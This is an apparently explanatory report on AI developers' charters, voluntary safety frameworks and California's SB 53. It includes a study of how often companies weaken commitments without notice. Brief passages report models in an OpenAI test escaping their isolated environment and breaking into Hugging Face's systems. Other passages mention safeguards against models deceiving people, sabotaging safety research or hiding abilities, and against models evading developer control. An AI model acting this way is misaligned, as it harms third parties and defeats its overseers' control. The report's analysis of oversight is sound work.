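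Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 under the name "Anthropic, PBC", with Delaware as its state of incorporation, so it remained a public benefit corporation as it prepared to go public. But control of the company had changed since the 2024 certificate. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company through a new class of share and that, together with employees, they can overrule the Trust.

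### OpenAI's charter and the attorneys general

OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025. Its certificate is unusual because the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in it. They reviewed the restructuring because they supervise charities and OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's are in a parallel statement, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises.

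The most important commitment removes the directors' balancing duty on safety and security issues, which they must decide on the basis of the mission alone, without weighing stockholders' financial interests or anything else. OpenAI had to write this rule into its certificate. Stein-Perlman found nothing like it in Anthropic's certificate in 2024. OpenAI's certificate is therefore stricter on this point, even though OpenAI's restructuring attracted much more criticism than anything in Anthropic's papers.

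The mission is the single sentence about artificial general intelligence in the nonprofit's 2024 tax return. When the Delaware officials described it, they added "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The word "safely" had disappeared from the tax return, but OpenAI had meanwhile accepted a much firmer safety rule in its charter, which someone reading only the tax return would miss.

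The other commitments are about who applies this rule. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. The nonprofit appoints those directors. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before approving a change. If xAI had been under the same condition, an official would have known about its amendment before it took effect, although the public might not have.

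The fullest outside analysis is Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that includes two LASST lawyers and a former OpenAI employee. The coalition had campaigned against the restructuring, so its verdict that the result was "a substantial improvement" on the original plan is more credible. It also found a provision in the certificate that the Delaware summary omits. Two-thirds of the company's shareholders can also dismiss directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could in principle use this power against a director who they think gives the mission too much weight.

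The Not For Private Gain coalition regretted two limits. The mission-only rule covers safety and security but not other areas where OpenAI's commercial interests could conflict with its mission, such as lobbying. The certificate also does not incorporate OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles that the company must publish. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The coalition concluded that this promise does not legally bind the company because it is outside the certificate.

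Anyone can read the certificate, the California agreement and Delaware's statement. But several documents that determine what they mean in practice are private:

- a resolution of September 2024 in which the nonprofit's board set out the safety committee's authority
- the contract that gives the committee a right to approve the company's actions on safety
- the agreement under which the company supplies the nonprofit with staff and technology

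No public text precisely defines a "safety and security" issue. If OpenAI treated the release of a larger model as a safety matter but the decision to train it as a business matter, outsiders would have no way to find out.

### Whether anyone can enforce a charter

When OpenAI completed its restructuring, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has appeared since. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's case against OpenAI that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had held up others. He said he met no resistance. This became public only through the lawsuit, and the public still does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

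In a follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2026) went through the agreements point by point and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, mainly because of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

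That was a serious safety failure, but it does not prove a breach of the charter. The rule limits what directors may consider, and a board can make a terrible decision while considering only the mission. Proving a breach would require minutes or emails showing that directors weighed revenue against safety. An attorney general can demand such records, but a researcher comparing public documents cannot.

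By September 2026 OpenAI had not amended the certificate, so comparing versions would have found no changes despite an eventful year. OpenAI had also not yet published the yearly report on its mission that the agreements require, or named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The deadline for naming that director was late October. These commitments are the easiest to check, because a reader only needs to see whether the report has been published and the director named.

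Two attorneys general can take OpenAI to court. Disputes under its agreement with California go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so no attorney general has a comparable role in enforcing its purpose. Enforcement is left to stockholders, as it was at xAI. Nevada law also rules out damages against a company for failing to produce a public benefit, but it lets a company name other people who may sue, so an AI developer there could give a safety organisation that right in its articles.

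Suits over the balancing duty seem to be very rare, probably in part because of Delaware's ownership threshold. Stockholders of a private company must together own at least 2% of it to bring a claim. For OpenAI, that would be about $10 billion worth of shares, based on the roughly $500 billion valuation implied by the nonprofit's stake when the company restructured. Once a company lists its shares, $2 million worth is enough. Listing would bring Anthropic investors who want profit, but it would also let a small fund, or a few wealthy individuals acting together, ask a court whether its directors had done any balancing at all. The plaintiffs would still have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision.

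## Voluntary safety frameworks and how often they are weakened without notice

AI companies' safety frameworks describe how they test their models and when they would hold one back, which corporate charters rarely cover. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and twelve did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that agreed but had not published one. No law required the early frameworks, so a company that regretted a commitment could change it by publishing a new version. How often and how openly companies did this provides a baseline for judging the filings that laws now require.

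### Finding the old versions

Counting the changes requires copies of the earlier versions. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, keeps a log called the AI Policy Watchtower, which records edits to the companies' policy documents, including edits they never announced. Such a log proves that unannounced edits happen, but it can't show what share of edits are unannounced, because nobody has counted all the edits.

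Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve frameworks. Zhu used trackers only as leads and confirmed each version from company pages or from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves dated copies of web pages. Fourteen of the files came from the archive. Nine times, a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of these replacements were harmless, such as Google DeepMind's correction to the spelling of a contributor's surname, and only Meta's, in March 2025, changed any commitment in substance.

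### How the changes were counted

Seven developers had published more than one labelled version: Anthropic nine, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver two each. Zhu traced twelve of the resulting nineteen revisions for the main count. Five of the other seven are Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, so none of their edits can be silent.

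For each revision, Zhu checked whether each old commitment had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Zhu then read whatever the company had published about the revision and judged whether someone who read only that would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change counts as announced. It counts as partially announced if the company named the topic but not the direction or substance, and as silent if the company left it out. Changes in revisions that the company never explained are coded "no changelog", and all of these are xAI's.

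With A announced, P partially announced and S silent changes, Zhu calculates two rates:

- strict rate = (P + S) / (A + P + S)
- lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

Microsoft's 2026 revision, for example, made 21 material changes. Microsoft announced three, partially announced five and left out thirteen. Its strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 18/21, or 86%, and its lenient rate, which excludes them, is 13/21, or 62%.

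| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
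| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, first to second draft (February 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI, second draft to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
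| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

### How often companies admitted a retreat

In the eight revisions that a company explained, companies clearly announced about a third of their material changes, described another third too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed, and left out the rest. The share of changes made without notice is therefore 64% if vague descriptions count as no notice (the strict rate) and 30% if they count as notice (the lenient rate).

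The counts also give a rough estimate of how often voluntary commitments survive a revision. The older versions in the twelve pairs contained 536 commitments. By the next version, 230 of these (43%) were weaker, gone or in another document, and about 14% were stronger. These figures probably overstate how much a typical revision changes, because the redlined revisions that Zhu left out seem to be smaller. Zhu traced one of them as a check, and 56 of its 60 existing commitments had not changed materially.

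Companies clearly announced only 57 of those 230 weakenings. They partially announced 69 and left 61 out of their announcements. The other 43 were in revisions that xAI did not explain.

Zhu finds that companies omitted weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but were more likely to be vague when they mentioned a weakening. Under the lenient rate, which counts only changes that went unmentioned, the figures were 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Under the strict rate, which also counts vague mentions, they were 70% and 52%. One example of a vague mention is a changelog that refers to "adjusting" a schedule that has become half as frequent. The evidence for the gap under the strict rate is weaker than the standard statistical test suggests. The test treats the changes as independent, but one team may have written the whole account of a revision. Several revisions also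 contain only two to four strengthenings to compare.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 2 of Meta's strengthened more commitments than they weakened. Meta also stated in its changelog that it had weakened its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Longer explanations of a revision were not much more complete. Explanations with more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. A redline, which marks the changes in the text itself, is more dependable. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

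### How far to trust the numbers

The lenient rate is much less stable than the strict rate. Before Zhu rechecked the disputed codes, the strict rate was 67% and the lenient rate was 53%. The recheck moved 80 changes from silent to partially announced, which lowered the lenient rate to about its present level but barely affected the strict rate. It is therefore fairly safe to say that companies clearly announce only about a third of changes, but less safe to say that they never mention 30% of them.

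Both rates also fell when Zhu counted whole sections rather than single commitments, the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Zhu also acknowledges that the same person wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes. The other coders were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sample includes Anthropic's own policy. The early corrections mostly went against the hypothesis, which is reassuring but no substitute for a second human coder. The study also has no comparison group. Nobody has measured how often banks or drug companies explain changes to their published standards, so 64% could be normal.

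In January 2026, California began requiring frameworks and a justification for material changes to them, so the sample isn't purely voluntary. The strict rate was 60% for the three explained revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. Those numbers are too small to judge the law, but they don't suggest that companies became more forthcoming.

### Three edits

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 with a changelog of twelve items, none of which mentions footnote 6. The framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches the "High" capability level. Under footnote 6, models that OpenAI derives from a model below that level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if they are made by distillation (training a model to imitate the original), fine-tuning (training the original further) or quantisation (storing the original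 less precisely to make it cheaper to run).

This is reasonable for quantised models, since compression rarely makes a model more capable. Fine-tuning is different because further training can add abilities the original lacked. The word "ordinarily" lets OpenAI make exceptions, but outsiders cannot tell when it would. Still, the omission doesn't look like a cover-up. OpenAI states in item 11 of the same changelog that it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, and it would have had more reason to hide that change.

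xAI's change was larger. In February 2025 it committed to having external red teams, outsiders who try to defeat a system's protections, test its safeguards. In the August version, as Stelling and colleagues found, no such commitment remained. xAI wrote only that it "may also provide" vetted red teams or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications. Letting someone read a report is a much smaller concession than letting them attack the system. Zhu treats that sentence as a separate promise about disclosure and traces the testing commitment to another passage, where it survives without the outsiders. Both readings make it a weakening. In xAI's defence, the February text was labelled a draft, and companies are entitled to change drafts. But xAI published nothing to explain the change.

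Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to updating its safety cases, the structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In version 2.0 of its framework, a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Google DeepMind no longer promises to update them, and the prompt for an update is now a problem found after release. The company announced version 3.0 in a post titled "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". By Zhu's coding, the post mentioned three of the seven commitments that became stronger and none of the seventeen that became weaker.

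### What the frameworks promised in the first place

A revision matters less if the original framework committed the company to little. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency.

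Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company.

Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what is necessary. A better comparison is with a framework that combines the best provision any company has adopted on each criterion. That framework would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so the companies could promise much more just by adopting provisions that others already have. All twelve scored zero on some criteria, including letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

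xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points. xAI replaced firm wording with "may" in several places, including a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately". Google DeepMind removed the names of three councils that oversee the framework, and introduced a provision that lets it take account of how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. It also made its danger thresholds vaguer. One of them had been AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and the new version refers only to "historical rates". Without the number, it is much harder for an outsider to argue that a model has crossed the line. Google DeepMind's post described its definitions as "sharpened".

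Stelling and colleagues list only the changes that lowered a score, which makes the xAI and Google DeepMind revisions look more one-sided than they were. Zhu counted ten commitments strengthened in xAI's revision and seven in Google DeepMind's, although each company weakened more commitments than it strengthened.

xAI's framework is the most troubling case because of the timing of its changes. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI may have had good technical reasons to drop the thresholds, but it gave none.

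### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic made the best-known retreat, and did so publicly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, has no such unilateral commitment.

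The main reason Anthropic gives in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical difficulties:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
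- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness.
- **Cost.** The strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (excerpted in Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

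In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards, publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and report on its models' risks every three to six months. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. It also agreed to let external reviewers of its risk reports publish criticism freely, apart from confidential material. All twelve frameworks had scored zero on this kind of promise. But external review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information.

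*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI, gives the fullest assessment. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a promise. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports, and they argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an early draft. He told *TIME* that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

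Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the update more favourably, chiefly because they think the roadmap and risk reports will make Anthropic more transparent, even though it will mostly be assessing itself. The loss of the pause commitment troubled them less than it did other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. They also relay Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. That is a fair argument for changing the policy, but Anthropic's default safeguards are now weaker, and it needs a reason to raise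 them rather than a reason to lower them.

The revision was also less open than the announcement suggests. The changelog has two sentences, one calling the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and the other linking to the post. Of the 86 material changes that Zhu found, Anthropic clearly announced 28, partially announced 31 and left out 27. For instance, it dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund noticed that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy without explanation.

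Anthropic had also begun to retreat earlier from its commitment to pause. In the first version, it committed to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In October 2024, for models that needed the next level of safeguards, it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision, and in its changelog Anthropic described itself as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A narrower promise to pause training on security grounds remained in place until 2026.

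Anthropic has since published a redline with every revision. The revisions still include retreats, but readers can find them. Zhu coded four of the five material changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) as weakenings, while Anthropic called its changes "mostly clarificatory". Anthropic was more candid in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It will now share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, because it says some of the information is too sensitive to circulate in a growing company. That is plausible, but Anthropic had been relying on the employees who saw the full reports to object if the public version hid too much.

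### Whether weaker words mean weaker practice

All of this evidence concerns the wording of policies, not what companies do. A company can tighten its procedures while simplifying the document that describes them, or drop a commitment because experience showed it was badly designed, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge about the revisions they criticise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for example, contains more weakenings than any other revision in Zhu's sample, yet Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

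A company can also break a commitment without changing the text of its framework. xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

A weakened framework suggests what a company wants to be free to do later, but it is poor evidence that the company has become less careful. Nobody could enforce Anthropic's old commitment in court, so its force came mostly from the embarrassment the company would have faced if it had released a model without adequate safeguards.

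An independent audit could show whether practice had changed, but few companies had promised one. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest mark for external audit to G42, which commits to a yearly check that it is following its framework. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

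## California's required safety frameworks

Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, an AI company that breaks its own safety framework may also be breaking California law. By September the Midas Project, the nonprofit behind the AI Policy Watchtower, had twice accused OpenAI of violations. Both disputes largely concerned what OpenAI had promised and in which document.

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required safety measures before training began, yearly independent audits, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties for repeat violations would have risen to 30% of a model's computing cost. Legislators dropped or softened all of these provisions in SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called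 "very light-touch".

### Who must publish a framework, and what goes in it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large, and must publish a framework, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory could qualify because of its parent company's revenue.

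Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must report serious incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. But they don't face the civil penalty for violating these duties, because it applies only to large developers.

The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

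- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that encouraged thousands of people to harm themselves would probably fall outside this definition, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

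A framework must address ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside testing, and how the developer protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Because the developer only has to describe its approach to each subject, it could probably satisfy the requirement on outside testing by writing that it decides case by case whether to use outside evaluators.

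### Changing the text, and lying about it

Zhu points out that the legislature did not define "material modification," the kind of change that a developer must publish and justify within 30 days. It also set no standard for the justification, so a single sentence might be enough. Because the legislature did not require advance notice, a developer could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and publish the change four weeks later. The statute does not settle whether the old text would still bind the developer in the meantime.

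SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The first ban covers what companies say about their voluntary policies. If a company falsely announced that it had completed every review promised in such a policy, the state could sue over the announcement even though the policy was not binding.

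A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This defence does not cover conduct, so a developer that misreads its own framework in good faith and skips a required test can still owe a penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general could therefore seek a redacted passage years after publication.

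### What only the state sees

Some of the most useful information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters.

| Document | Who writes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Emergency Services staff with a specific need to know |
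| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Emergency Services |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| Anonymised summary of incident reports | Emergency Services | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | The legislature and the governor |
| Anonymised summary of whistleblower reports | The attorney general | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | The legislature and the governor |

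The first two documents are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security.

This confidentiality limits the public record most for unreleased models. A developer does not have to publish a summary of its risk assessments until it releases a model. While it uses the model only in-house, it sends a summary only to the state.

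Whistleblowers could supply evidence of some broken commitments that comparing documents would not reveal, such as a promised test that never took place. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents may report violations to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

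### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said it would use the framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy", reflecting what it thinks best practice should be.

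The split between the compliance framework and the voluntary policy determines which promises California can enforce. The table draws on Anthropic's description of the compliance framework, the passages and changelog that Zhu reproduces, and the current version of the voluntary policy.

| Promise | Where Anthropic makes it | Can California penalise a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort models into risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control | Compliance framework | Yes |
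| Regularly test security controls and have them independently reviewed | Compliance framework | Yes |
| Publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update | Compliance framework | Yes |
| Delay a highly capable model in certain competitive situations | Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
| Publish risk reports every three to six months | Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
| Submit some risk reports to external reviewers | Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
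| Maintain a public roadmap of safety goals | Responsible Scaling Policy | No |

The promises most likely to slow Anthropic down or embarrass it are in its voluntary document. They do not appear in Anthropic's announcement of the compliance framework or in the framework's changelog. Anthropic could drop external review at any time without having to justify the change to California, as long as it did not mislead anyone about having done so.

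The division between required and voluntary documents may be open to legal challenge. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition. An attorney general might argue that a company cannot exempt its real protocols from the law by calling them voluntary. Anthropic could answer that the law requires one framework covering ten listed subjects, and that it has published one. That seems the more natural reading, but it gives companies an incentive to put their most demanding promises in other documents.

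Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for plans to audit the company's security, which Anthropic expected to include sample checks of its controls and tests by "industry-renowned" red-teamers. Version 3.0 dropped the passage. Zhu treats the commitment as moved to Anthropic's compliance framework, because the framework states that the company's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". California can enforce that statement, but it is so general that a breach would be hard to identify. It is also unclear when the statement first appeared, because Zhu took it from the July 2026 version of the framework and could not obtain the earlier ones.

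Those missing versions are the main weakness of the compliance framework as a public record. Its changelog lists four:

| Version | Date | Main change that Anthropic lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised risk tiers in all four categories; added early tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical or biological weapons |
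| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again |

By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the first three from the portal where it hosts the framework. The portal had also made the first version hard to download or copy, so fewer readers probably saved it.

Anthropic gave reasons for the changes. For example, it revised the research threshold in June "to better reflect the underlying threat model" and in July to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. These reasons may well satisfy the law. But without the old text, readers cannot tell from the June entry whether Anthropic made the threshold easier or harder to reach. If it became harder to reach, a model that would have triggered extra safeguards in May might not have triggered them in July.

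The dates also suggest that updates to the enforceable compliance framework follow updates to the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 1.1 of the framework appeared six days after version 3.0 of the policy, and version 2 appeared sixteen days after version 3.4. The voluntary policy might therefore indicate what California will soon be able to enforce.

In its December announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The law makes it harder to quietly abandon a commitment in the compliance framework, since the developer must publish some notice within 30 days. It doesn't protect commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy this way, and Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in that policy two months after the announcement.

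### Did the justifications appear?

Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta all revised their frameworks between February and April 2026, and each published an account of the changes. By Zhu's count, Microsoft used 291 words for 21 material changes, Google DeepMind 358 words for 27, and Meta 1,353 words for 81. Each account omitted some changes, but all three might still pass as justifications under a law that sets no minimum.

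xAI is the exception. It published a framework dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and a revised version dated 30 June 2026, for which Zhu found no explanation.

In the December version, xAI required that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, before it could be deployed. That limit was undemanding, but anyone with access to the model could run the test. In the June version, xAI wrote instead that it applies acceptance criteria "incorporating a margin of security", without giving a number that outsiders could check.

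If this document is xAI's framework under SB 53, a justification was due by 30 July. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and xAI may have published a justification that Zhu did not find. But if none exists, the violation would be unusually easy to prove, because the attorney general would not have to interpret a disputed clause or inspect a model.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. In that framework, OpenAI had promised safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026,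 *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, *Fortune*).

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the clause. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability and so did not need the safeguards. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model.

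The complaint depends first on what the clause requires. If high cyber capability is enough by itself, OpenAI's own rating of the model triggered the requirement for safeguards, and releasing the model without them was a breach. If the clause also requires long-range autonomy, the outcome depends on whether the model had it.

On the first question, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. A developer therefore has some reason to write its framework vaguely, since it can choose the convenient meaning later.

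If OpenAI's clarification changed what the framework required, it was arguably a material modification, which would have required OpenAI to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. If it changed nothing, OpenAI can't use it to excuse a breach of the original text, though it may be evidence of how OpenAI had understood the clause all along.

To assess the model's long-range autonomy, OpenAI relied on "proxy evaluations", tests that it believes indicate this ability, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a fair reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but it does not show that the newer model met whatever standard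 OpenAI had in mind. Neither side can settle the question because OpenAI has not published that standard.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Because only the attorney general can sue, the Midas Project could not take the dispute to court itself.

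### The complaint about the Astra release

The second complaint requires less interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) describes it as the document that SB 53 requires. OpenAI said in the framework that it would assess each new model in four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would then assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each area, with different safeguards for each tier.

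OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards, the safety reports that accompanied these three releases, gave a tier in any of the four areas. On 14 September, *Fortune* reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had violated the law at least three times that year.

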